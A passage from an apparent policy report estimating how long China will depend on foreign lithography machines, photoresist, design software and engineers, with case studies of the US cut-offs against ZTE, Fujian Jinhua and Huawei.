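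Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post objected that one company's history is weak evidence. One thought the upper limit should allow for China never succeeding, and another suggested adjusting for the number of engineers at work. The first criticism implies a later date and the second an earlier one, so both are good reasons to widen the range.

The July news suggests that China is roughly on the AI Futures Project's schedule, although ChinaTechNews presented it as an embarrassment for the forecast. The five machines are still awaiting qualification and are far from large-scale commercial use. The AI Futures Project already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and expected the resulting machine to resemble the NXT:1950i, the same model the Financial Times chose. China would be well ahead of the forecast if Chinese machines were printing 7 nm wafers in volume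 by 2030. The AI Futures Project had not revised its dates by late July.

The headline of *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gave a later date that month, saying that China would complete its first viable machine capable of 7 nm by 2038. This is the latest date in the AI Futures Project's range for immersion DUV, so it is probably not an independent forecast.

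Other forecasters expect faster progress, partly because they are forecasting easier milestones. The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years (between 2028 and 2031), according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Those machines would not necessarily be good enough for 7 nm chips. In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that a Chinese immersion machine would be used in volume production before 2028. A single production line making 28 nm chips might satisfy the question as worded.

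Chinese industry leaders have proposed targets that fit the slower forecasts better. In an article that the AI Futures Project cites, prominent academics and executives from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC suggested goals for the five-year plan ending in 2030. They wanted stable production at 14 nm, but only trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line. Large-scale use at 7 nm would presumably take a few more years, so the early to mid-2030s seems the best estimate.

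### The Shenzhen prototype and later EUV news

China has built a prototype EUV machine but has not yet delivered one. Potkin reported that a team including former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

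Those dates are compatible with the AI Futures Project's late 2030s, because they are for a few working chips from a prototype rather than commercial production. ASML had a full prototype in 2010, and TSMC began using EUV for commercial 5 nm production ten years later. China could shorten that interval, but its prototype relies on parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. A commercial programme would need a steady supply of new parts.

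News since then has mostly concerned the light source. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the Shenzhen machine had still not exposed a wafer. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source with an output of about 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported that the company expected to take three to five years to commercialise it, and noted that a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

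ASML's production machines have light sources of roughly 600 watts. A 15-watt source has a fortieth of that power, so each exposure would take about 40 times as long, all else equal. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, a sixth of ASML's figure, by a different method. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names long-term stability as another major obstacle. A fab needs the light to stay steady for months, so a brief demonstration is weak evidence that a source is ready for production.

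In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), experts interviewed by Jo doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. UBS also thinks it unlikely. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the US and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warns that rumours of Chinese machines capable of 5 nm have circulated for years and proved false.

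Metaculus forecasters were much more optimistic in September 2025, giving a 90% chance that a Chinese fab would use EUV in volume production before 2033. But the question doesn't require the machine to be Chinese, so it could resolve yes if the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China.

### Lenses, lasers, stages and pumps

Optics may be the hardest part to replace. An immersion machine focuses the mask pattern through a column of extremely precise lenses. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. Zeiss's mirrors take months to make. Potkin's sources said the Shenzhen prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because its builders struggled to obtain comparable optics.

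The same weakness affects China's immersion machines. Stanciuc cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's flagship model contains Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses presumably came from old ASML machines or through intermediaries. If Yuliangsheng has to take apart one ASML machine to build one of its own, China ends up with no more machines than before. China can build a few prototypes this way, but not enough machines to replace a fleet.

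UBS sees more progress in lasers, citing a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and laser subsystems. But patents don't show how long a laser lasts in a fab, which matters more for replacing ASML's supplier. A government contract that SMEE won in December 2025 gives one indication of the state of Chinese wafer stages. It is for a machine that aligns layers to within 15 nm, six times the error of ASML's best immersion machines. SMEE's machine uses older 248 nm light, so the comparison isn't direct, but multipatterning leaves little room for an error of that size.

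Vacuum pumps are essential for EUV machines and for most etching and deposition machines, so a ban on pumps would threaten several kinds of Chinese equipment at once. They matter less for immersion machines, which expose wafers at atmospheric pressure. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, masks and exposure environment for EUV each took about ten years to approach readiness for mass production. Chinese teams can work on all of these at the same time, but the machine won't be ready until the last of them is.

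Aishengna also buys some critical parts from Japan. Supplier delays had already limited its planned output for 2026 to about five machines. Japan could probably stop much of the planned increase to 20 by withholding those parts, unless Aishengna has a stockpile or can find another supplier.

### What 90% local sourcing means

In November 2026 SMEE said that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That claim probably doesn't cover immersion machines, because after a restructuring in 2024 SMEE reportedly kept the older types of lithography while Aishengna took over immersion, according to Digital Citizen's *Shanghai Aishengna Reportedly Leads China's Push Into Domestic DUV Lithography*. The most advanced machine SMEE is known to sell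 is a 90 nm model.

Even for an immersion machine, 90% would be weak evidence of independence. A percentage based on the number of parts counts a bracket the same as a projection lens, and Chinese companies will replace the easiest parts first. A part from a Chinese supplier may also contain foreign components.

Losing any of the remaining 10% can still stop production, because a lithography machine needs all of its key parts. Suppose a machine has 1,000 of these parts and 100 are foreign. If each foreign part has a 99% chance of staying available after a cut-off, the chance that all 100 stay available is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 10 foreign parts, it would be about 90%. This assumes that the risks are independent, but a Japanese export ban could remove many parts at once.

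Withholding subcomponents would limit the growth of China's domestic fleet well before it disabled the machines already in use. Aishengna can't finish a new machine without a lens, so its output would stop when its stock of lenses ran out, while a machine already in a fab needs another lens only if the first one fails.

### Photoresist

Lithography machines, Chinese or foreign, are useless without photoresist. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist for DUV machines and have barely begun research on the kind that EUV machines need. Most of the rest comes from Japan.

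Photoresist is harder to stockpile than HBM or spare parts because it typically deteriorates within about a year. Switching to another supplier's product also takes time, because a different resist changes how the pattern prints. Engineers have to adjust and retest the process, and yield may suffer in the meantime.

A Japanese ban could therefore affect production sooner than a ban on lithography machines. It would also affect every ASML machine in China, not just new Chinese machines. As with spare parts, though, a ban on the whole country would hit many fabs that don't make AI chips, while a ban on advanced fabs alone would still let some supplies reach them.

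Chinese companies have sometimes expanded quickly from a small base. Their share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025. If their share of photoresist also grew 3.5-fold every three years, it would rise from 1% in 2026 to about 12% in 2032 and 43% in 2035. Photoresist may not follow the same path. A ban would give Chinese producers more customers and money, and the government could reserve the best domestic supply for AI chips, which need only a fraction of the country's photoresist.

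### Etching, deposition and inspection

China is further along in the other main kinds of chipmaking equipment than in lithography. Chinese suppliers accounted for more than 40% of purchases of etching and deposition machines in 2025 and 25% of purchases of measuring and inspection machines, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware. Their share in lithography was 18%, mostly in equipment for older chips and packaging. Zakaria estimates that China meets only about 15% of its needs in advanced etching, which suggests that the overall figures overstate its progress in etching too.

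YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 export controls. TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards fabs built mostly with Chinese machines. A new ban on American etching machines would therefore threaten YMTC less than it would have a few years ago. Inspection machines probably offer more leverage, because fabs without good ones take longer to find the cause of defects, including those from an unproven Chinese lithography machine.

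### Four separate windows

The windows below are for AI accelerators. They assume a cut-off at the start of 2027, except for EUV machines, which China has never been able to buy. The windows draw on the forecasts above, but the dates for subcomponents and photoresist are much less certain because no comparable forecast supports them.

| Withheld input | When production or growth would suffer | When Chinese supply could be adequate |
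|---|---|---|
| New immersion DUV machines | 2027–2028, once fabs have installed those already bought | About 2032–2036 |
| EUV machines | Already | About 2037–2044 |
| Subcomponents for Chinese machines | 2027, unless toolmakers have large stocks | Mid-2030s or later |
| Photoresist | Within about a year | Perhaps 2030–2035 |

A ban on new immersion machines would slow the growth of Chinese chipmaking, but the machines already installed would keep running as long as servicing continued. The period in which dependence on foreign machines could help enforce compute limits could end a few years earlier if Chinese machines took over enough of the less demanding work.

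EUV is the lithography dependency that will last longest, but China has no EUV machines to take away. Withholding them keeps Chinese chips less dense and more expensive to make, so China needs more wafers for the same computing power. SMIC can still make accelerators with multipatterning.

Subcomponents would give little leverage in 2027, when a complete cut-off might deprive China of 20 new machines, about 6% of its ASML fleet. They would matter more in the early 2030s if China came to rely on its own machines but still imported lenses or other critical parts. This leverage could last longer than the leverage from complete immersion machines, since a Chinese machine can be in large-scale commercial use and still contain foreign parts.

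Cutting off photoresist could have the fastest and deepest effect, because existing production depends on it and it can't be stored for long. That leverage would end sooner for AI chips than for Chinese chipmaking as a whole if a few domestic resists proved good enough for SMIC's most advanced lines.

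## Design software and engineers

Design software and experienced engineers both supply knowledge. Unlike photoresist, which spoils, and lasers, which wear out, knowledge stays in a country after its foreign suppliers leave. A government that withdraws the software and engineers can stop China from learning more, but it can't take back what Chinese companies already know. Software is partly an exception because vendors usually license it for a fixed term.

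### From an idea to a file for the fab

Engineers start by describing in code what a chip should do. EDA software simulates this description to find mistakes, then converts it into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that carry out the chip's calculations. Place-and-route software sets where each gate goes on the die and how wires connect the gates. Other programs calculate whether signals will arrive on time. In a chip running at 2 GHz, a signal has 500 picoseconds to complete each step. If the slowest signal really takes 10% longer than that, the chip will run reliably only at about 1.8 GHz.

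In the final check, called sign-off, the software compares every shape in the layout with the fab's rules and confirms that the layout still matches the intended circuit. The designer then sends the finished file to the fab, a step called tape-out. Most designs still contain mistakes at this point. Only 14% succeed on the first tape-out, down from 24% two years earlier, according to Siemens figures cited in TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). A failure can cause months of delay and require a new set of masks, so even slightly worse software could be expensive.

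Each manufacturing process has its own process design kit, which contains the fab's rules for widths and spacings, models of how its transistors behave, and usually a library of ready-made gates. A layout for TSMC's 5 nm process therefore won't work on SMIC's N+3. Foreign governments can't withhold the data in SMIC's kits, because SMIC can measure it on its own wafers, but the kits also have to work with the designer's software. SemiAnalysis' *EDA Market Primer* lists design kits among the advantages that protect the leading software vendors from competition.

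Designers also depend on the vendor after installing the software. Updates fix errors and add support for new processes, and the vendor's engineers help with results that designers can't explain. An old copy will work until its licence key expires but gradually becomes less suitable for new chips.

### Three vendors and a 40-day cut-off

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 70% of China's EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). The Republic of Agora (2025) puts their share at nearly 70% and says it has fallen as Chinese vendors have grown. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) puts it at 80 to 90% and values the market at about $3.75 billion in 2024.

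Company revenues give a rough idea of each company's share. Synopsys earned $989.5 million in China in its 2024 financial year and Cadence earned $550 million, or about 26% and 15% of a $3.75 billion market. For the three to hold 70%, Siemens would need another 29%, or about $1.1 billion. That looks too high for a company with 13% of the world market, so either the market is smaller than Caixin's summary suggests or the combined share is below 70%. Siemens still matters more than its revenue suggests. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that more than 90% of chip designers use Siemens's Calibre software for sign-off.

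The United States has restricted chip design software in stages. It cut off Huawei in 2019, according to *EDA：断供背景下国产替代曙光已现* (2025), a Chinese research note. In August 2022 it restricted tools for designing gate-all-around transistors, which Samsung introduced at 3 nm and TSMC at 2 nm. In December 2024 it added software for multipatterning and for correcting mask patterns, and controlled licence keys for the first time. A Chinese company that couldn't renew its key could therefore lose the use of a program it had already bought.

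The broadest restriction came in May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, wrote to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). The letters required a licence to send most EDA software to anyone in China. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) notes that such letters usually name particular customers, but here BIS treated the whole country as a risk.

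A source at a Chinese chip designer told Caixin that by 29 May Chinese customers could not download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) confirmed that Siemens had restricted access to all the controlled software and technology. Synopsys stopped all sales, shipments and new orders in China and closed its online support service there. Software already installed kept working, but Kirkland advised that the vendors could not update, patch or otherwise service it.

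Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that BIS had withdrawn the restrictions, and by the next day Cadence and Siemens had reported the same. The restrictions had lasted 34 days for Synopsys and about 40 for the other two. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* describes the reversal as part of a deal over Chinese rare earths. Cadence began restoring its customers' access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025).

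Even this short interruption had some effect. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Synopsys had missed its revenue forecasts and that its chief executive blamed much of this on the restrictions, saying they had disrupted the start of new chip designs in China. The worst shortfall was in ready-made circuit designs, which customers buy early in a project. But Synopsys also had trouble with a large manufacturing customer, so the restrictions don't explain the whole shortfall.

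The episode was too short to show what a year without renewals would do. If every licence lasted three years and expiry dates were evenly spread, only about 4% would expire in 40 days, compared with a third in a year and half in 18 months. Designers could also manage without support for a few weeks, or finish a project with the software they had, but a longer cut-off would force them to choose new tools.

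The US government does not appear to have restored the general restriction, but it left the older controls on Huawei and on the most advanced tools in place. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it harder for foreign fabs and packaging companies to handle advanced chips for certain designers, including Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule lists no new control on design software. Synopsys still sees China as a market. In October 2026 one of its executives said it was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to develop design tools for Chinese customers, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026).

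### What Chinese software can do

Empyrean, the leading Chinese EDA company, had revenue of 1.325 billion yuan (about $190 million) in 2025, while its American rivals Synopsys and Cadence each had revenue of more than $5 billion, according to 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026), which summarises a broker's report. TrendForce estimated that Chinese vendors met just over 10% of the country's EDA needs in 2024.

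Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, gave a more encouraging figure in October 2026, saying in 东方财富网's *华大九天刘伟平：国产EDA工具覆盖率已提升到85%* (2026) that Chinese vendors had tools for 85% of design tasks, up from less than 30%. But Liu also said that the tools could not yet support the whole process from design to manufacture, and that some needed to perform better. These gaps matter more than the percentage, as with SMEE's claim of 90% local parts.

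| Design stage | Evidence on Chinese tools |
|---|---|
| Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals | Empyrean covers every step |
| Digital circuits, which make up most of an accelerator | Empyrean covers about 80% of the tools and has invested in other companies to fill gaps |
| Place-and-route, late corrections and circuits for testing | Empyrean was still signing agreements with partners in October 2026 |
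| Sign-off | Empyrean has tools, but most Chinese designers used Calibre in 2025 |
| Preparing designs for manufacture | Chinese tools have more than half the domestic market, by Liu's account |

The evidence on analogue and digital tools comes from brokers' reports summarised by 中财网, including *华大九天AI+韬定律双轮驱动 全流程EDA加速替代* (2026). 中财网's *AI+EDA全流程突破 华大九天国产替代加速* (2026) reports the partnerships. Brokers who recommend a company's shares have a reason to be optimistic, but the partnership agreements are useful evidence of where Empyrean needed help. Place-and-route is a serious gap for accelerators because nobody can arrange billions of transistors by hand.

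Progress by process generation is harder to judge. Caixin reported that Huawei and several Chinese software companies had developed tools for 14 nm and older processes by March 2023. Liu said in October that a Chinese EDA platform covered half of the main process generations and would probably reach 80% by the end of the year. 中财网's *华大九天AI+3DIC双轮驱动 国产EDA龙头加速突围* (2026) reports that Empyrean's design kits cover more than 70% of those at Chinese fabs. These percentages may include many older processes, while AI accelerators depend mainly on SMIC's 7 nm process and N+3.

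Empyrean's sales don't suggest that the 2025 cut-off caused a rush to Chinese software. Its revenue grew by 13% in the first half of 2026, although brokers expect growth of more than 40% a year. Customers may be testing Chinese tools before they pay for more of them, which would fit the 54% growth in Empyrean's revenue from technical services. Empyrean is also spending heavily to catch up, with a research budget of 411 million yuan in those six months, nearly three-quarters of its revenue.

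### Do Chinese designers need the newest tools?

Chinese companies can probably design accelerators for 5 to 7 nm processes without the newest foreign software. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and 5 nm chips in 2020, so design software from those years could handle similar designs. Many of the newest tools are for gate-all-around transistors, which SMIC does not yet make in volume. According to TrendForce, Chinese design software companies are weakest in tools for these transistors.

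The best evidence comes from Huawei, which lost normal access to American chip design software (EDA) in 2019 but still designed the Ascend 910C and 950. It may have used older foreign software alongside its own tools, and its chip design arm, HiSilicon, uses tools from Empyrean. Some Chinese companies also use unlicensed copies of foreign software, which come without reliable updates or support. A new ban would therefore hurt other Chinese chip designers more than Huawei.

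Licensed software can also reach users it was never approved for. In a US enforcement case, BIS found that Cadence had sold software to one Chinese company and then agreed to transfer it to another, Phytium. Both Chinese companies had links to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. Cadence knew or should have known how closely the companies were connected.

Older tools may cause more trouble in manufacturing. SMIC needs the multipatterning and mask-correction software that the December 2024 controls cover. Without it, a fab could keep printing an existing chip with its current masks, but might struggle to improve yield or introduce a denser process.

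Stacked chips could increase the need for new software. Huawei has used a technique called logic folding in phone processors and will later extend it to AI chips, according to a broker's report summarised by 中财网. Empyrean has developed tools to check three-dimensional layouts and simulate several dies together. If Chinese designers adopt different methods from Nvidia and TSMC, software written for foreign customers will gradually become less useful to them.

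### Know-how that moves with people

Some of the knowledge in Chinese design software came from engineers who had worked for the American vendors. Former Synopsys and Cadence staff lead Univista, a Shanghai company that took its first formal step towards a stock market listing in December 2025, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). Even engineers who take no code with them know which approaches failed at their old employers.

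Foreign engineers can provide written designs, hands-on skill or continuing advice. Anyone can copy a drawing or a list of process settings in seconds. Skill takes longer to pass on because much of it is hard to write down, such as how to tell which of several machines is causing a strange pattern of defects. Advice on new problems ends when the adviser leaves or stops answering.

People familiar with China's EUV project told Potkin that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without veterans of the company. The team recruited recently retired engineers born in China, who had detailed knowledge and were under fewer professional constraints than current staff. One recruit received an identity card with a false name and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

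The Chinese government had been recruiting semiconductor experts abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, joined a state research institute in Shanghai, where Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Two Chinese employees still at ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

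The project also tries to spread knowledge beyond the veterans. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera above each desk records the work, and those who succeed earn a bonus. Others can study the recordings to learn some of the hands-on skill, but they probably can't learn everything a veteran knows that way, especially about faults that appear only after a machine has run for months.

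### Why limits on engineers work slowly

The American rule barring "US persons" from supporting advanced Chinese fabs depends on a person's legal status, not their expertise. An engineer who gives up American citizenship and residence is no longer subject to it, and Dutch and Japanese engineers without American status never were.

Employers have few other ways to stop people from leaving. ASML told Potkin that it can't control where former employees work, although their contracts require them to protect confidential information. European privacy laws limit its ability to track them, and courts have trouble enforcing the contracts across borders. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support.

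Governments and companies can act earlier by limiting who gains access to the knowledge. The Dutch Ministry of Defence is developing rules that would require "knowledge institutions" to screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology. ASML lets only selected staff see information about EUV. These measures should reduce later losses, but they could exclude researchers who have done nothing wrong, and they don't affect engineers who have already left.

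Travel restrictions would mainly stop ongoing advice. A ban on visits could prevent foreign specialists from diagnosing a machine in person, though local service engineers would remain and some specialists could advise by telephone. Stopping retired engineers from moving to China would be much harder, legally and politically, especially if they were born there.

In a hypothetical example, a project has 50 foreign-trained engineers, each of whom trains two others a year. Foreign governments then stop it from recruiting any more. After three years, the project still has the original 50 and has trained 300 others. Without the ban, recruiting 20 a year would have added 60 engineers with first-hand and more recent experience. The ban slows learning, but the project's staff still have more expertise after three years than when it began.

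A veteran's knowledge also becomes less valuable as foreign technology advances. An engineer who left ASML in 2020 can't explain how the company solved a problem in 2025. This hardly matters if China is copying an older machine, but it matters more if China wants to catch up with ASML's newest models. Recruitment limits therefore have the most effect on the technologies China is furthest from mastering.

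### Whether AI shortens either dependency

AI systems are beginning to do some of the work of chip designers, but the clearest example so far uses American EDA software instead of replacing it. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys announced an agreement with OpenAI to develop a model called GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026). An engineer will be able to give it a goal, such as lower power use. Its agents will run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results, change the design and try again before the engineer reviews the outcome, according to *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026).

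If this works well, designers with access to Synopsys will need less time and perhaps fewer engineers. They could also become more dependent on Synopsys, because the agents need its tools to calculate whether a change helped. Chinese companies would then fall further behind if they lost access. The partnerships Synopsys is exploring in China could have the same effect, if the American government allowed them to continue.

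Empyrean is trying to build a domestic equivalent. In December 2026 it announced a partnership with a leading Chinese AI company. Empyrean supplies the design tools and test cases, and its partner supplies the models and agents (东方财富网's *华大九天与国产头部大模型企业开展“AI+EDA”战略合作* (2026) does not name the partner). AI that writes code could also help Empyrean develop the design tools it still lacks. This approach suits software better than lenses, because a program can be tested thousands of times without waiting for a factory.

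Neither partnership has published evidence of how much time it saves, and sign-off tools still need accurate measurements from a working fab. AI could give China adequate design software a year or more sooner, but the announcements don't support a precise figure. There is even less evidence that AI speeds up hands-on engineering, where a model can't learn why a particular laser fails unless someone has recorded the failures.

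### The windows for software and for engineers

If the three software vendors stopped all sales, licence renewals, updates and support at the start of 2027, chips already in production would be unaffected. Designers with valid licences could finish current projects, and most new designs would probably not suffer until 2028 or 2029. Chinese tools for 5 to 7 nm chips could be adequate by about 2028 to 2030, if Empyrean can fill its gaps in place-and-route and persuade designers to trust its sign-off tools. Software would therefore provide leverage for zero to two years, and it may already provide none over Huawei.

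During that window, new chips would be delayed or less efficient, but a state could still exceed a compute limit by making more chips of an existing design. Gate-all-around design tools might give leverage for longer, into the 2030s, but only once Chinese fabs could make chips that needed them.

Written designs and skills already in China provide no leverage. Cutting off further advice could slow repairs and process improvements within months, but the effect would fade over perhaps two to five years as Chinese staff gained experience. Limits on recruitment could slow progress on EUV until the late 2030s. They would have to begin long before any breach of an agreement, because a ban imposed afterwards would barely affect that year's accelerator production.

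## What earlier cut-offs did to the companies they hit

The estimates of how long dependence on foreign lithography, materials and software will last are forecasts, but several Chinese companies have already lost foreign supplies. The United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua that October, and Huawei in stages from May 2019. These cases are the best evidence on whether a cut-off stops a company or leads it to find replacements.

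### ZTE: a ban with terms for lifting it

In March 2017 ZTE admitted illegally exporting American goods to Iran and accepted penalties of $892 million. The settlement included a seven-year ban on buying from American suppliers, suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms. ZTE then told the US government that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but paid them bonuses instead. The government activated the ban on 15 April 2018, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018).

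American parts made up only 10 to 15% of ZTE's production costs, by an analyst's estimate in Bloomberg's *U.S. Ban Risks Leaving China's Rising Tech Star 'Half Dead'* (2018), but many had no easy substitute. ZTE bought 70% of its smartphone chips from one American company, Qualcomm, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Analysts thought ZTE had one to two months of stock. On 9 May, 24 days into the ban, it told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*, 2018). ZTE may have stopped earlier than the analysts expected because it had less stock of some parts than others, and a single missing chip can stop a phone from being made.

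ZTE agreed in June to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior managers. It also accepted a compliance team, chosen by the US government, for ten years. The government lifted the ban in July but can reimpose it during those ten years if ZTE commits new violations. TechCentral reported that ZTE had a plan to restart its idle factories within hours, and the company was profitable again by the fourth quarter. It still lost 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) over the year (Jiang, 2019, *China's ZTE Corp lost $1 billion in 2018, despite last quarter rebound*). The fine was about as large as the loss, so the loss overstates the damage from the parts cut-off.

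The ZTE case is the closest precedent for enforcing a compute limit by withholding supplies. ZTE had broken specific promises, it could get its supplies back by meeting specific terms, and monitors would watch for new violations. But ZTE was already under a suspended ban when it misled the government, so the threat alone hadn't deterred it, and it gave way only after it lost its supplies.

Politics also helped end the ban. On 13 May President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). Trump was negotiating a trade deal with China at the time. ZTE accepted harsh terms, but the United States might not have offered any without Xi's intervention.

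ZTE still depended on American parts more than seven years after a US ban nearly destroyed it. Reuters' *Chinas ZTE may pay more than US1 billion to the US* reported in December 2025 that the company was buying chips and other parts from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. The Commerce Department was reviewing whether alleged bribery abroad had breached the 2018 agreement, and could reinstate the ban, which could hurt ZTE again. Restored access to American parts probably made replacing them less urgent, which supports Huang's argument that sales preserve dependence.

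### Fujian Jinhua: cut off before volume production

Jinhua was a start-up with hardly any sales to lose. It was founded in February 2016 to make DRAM, and by late 2018 it had built a $6 billion plant and hired about 1,000 people, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Its pilot line made 5,000 usable wafers a month, 8% of the planned 60,000.

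The United States added Jinhua to the Entity List on 30 October 2018. American prosecutors also accused it of conspiring to steal Micron's technology through UMC, its Taiwanese partner. But the main reason given in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) was that Jinhua's new capacity threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. Unlike ZTE's ban, which was a punishment that ZTE could get lifted, the listing was an attempt to stop a competitor, and Jinhua could hardly remove the threat without giving up its business.

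Jinhua lost technical support first. Applied Materials staff left on the day of the announcement, and Lam Research and KLA also recalled their engineers. Although ASML is Dutch, it pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. UMC suspended its joint research with Jinhua on 31 October. The Chinese toolmaker Naura kept delivering equipment, but it had no substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

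The existing line lasted a little longer. Early in 2019 BusinessDay reported that Jinhua was running out of imported materials and would have to stop production by March, about five months after the ban. By then more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent there had gone home. An American official said fear of prosecution explained some of the reluctance to work there, so the export ban was not the only cause of the collapse.

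CXMT's history gives a rough idea of how Jinhua might have fared without the ban. CXMT also began in 2016 with local government money. In 2018 both had delayed trial production and planned mass production for the first half of 2019, according to I-Connect007's *Major Chinese Memory Companies Arrange Trial Production to Begin in 2H18*. After Jinhua's listing, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both to be forced out. But CXMT kept its access to foreign machines, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had 10% of the world DRAM market, according to CCPIT's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026).

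The ban probably explains only part of the difference. CXMT had a safer source of technology, because it licensed patents from the bankrupt German memory maker Qimonda and hired one of its senior engineers. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT's local government backers also covered 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan and kept paying until the company made its first annual profit in 2025. Jinhua had state money too, but its technology was the subject of a criminal case.

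An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. Later that year, DIGITIMES's *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* said the company had "recently emerged from US sanctions" and was expanding in an older kind of DRAM. An acquittal doesn't remove a company from the Entity List, however. In 2026 the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* still credited only CXMT with reaching mass production. Jinhua survived, but the cut-off set it back at least six years.

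### Huawei: three years without a new advanced chip

Huawei had started stockpiling about six months before its own listing in May 2019. Estimates of what it held range widely:

- two to three months of parts, according to an analyst quoted by Fortune (2019)
- between three months and a year of chips, according to reports cited by the Council on Foreign Relations
- 6 to 12 months of key parts and about three months of others, according to a Nikkei report summarised by Notebookcheck.

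These estimates could all be roughly right, because they cover different parts. Huawei had also begun looking for three or four suppliers of each component, instead of the one or two it had used before.

The listing did limited damage at first, because it mainly restricted American goods and TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed. Xinhua's *Huawei Reports Robust 2018 Revenue, Profit Growth* (2019) put Huawei's 2018 revenue at 721 billion yuan, and the company's later annual reports show revenue rising to 891 billion in 2020. The annual reports also show that Huawei used the time to prepare, increasing its inventories by about 73% in 2019.

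In May 2020 the United States extended the FDPR to chips that foreign fabs made for Huawei with American equipment. Chips already in production had 120 days to ship, so TSMC's deliveries ended in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. Part of the drop came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, but the cut-off led to that sale, since Honor could buy chips again only under new owners.

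Huawei returned to advanced phones in August 2023, 35 months after losing TSMC as a supplier, with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. The recovery was incomplete. The new chip was a generation behind the 5 nm processors TSMC had been making for Huawei in 2020, and Apple was about to introduce a 3 nm chip. Huawei's 2023 revenue of 704 billion yuan was still below its 2018 revenue.

Huawei's recovery also relied on foreign companies. SMIC printed the processor with ASML's immersion machines. When TechInsights took the phone apart, it found memory from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei. Huawei had replaced TSMC with a Chinese fab that depended on foreign machines, as the upstream view predicts.

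Huawei's accelerators recovered partly because it obtained TSMC dies in breach of the controls. SMIC's technology also still lags TSMC's. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, which would leave it at roughly half the density of TSMC's best process at the time.

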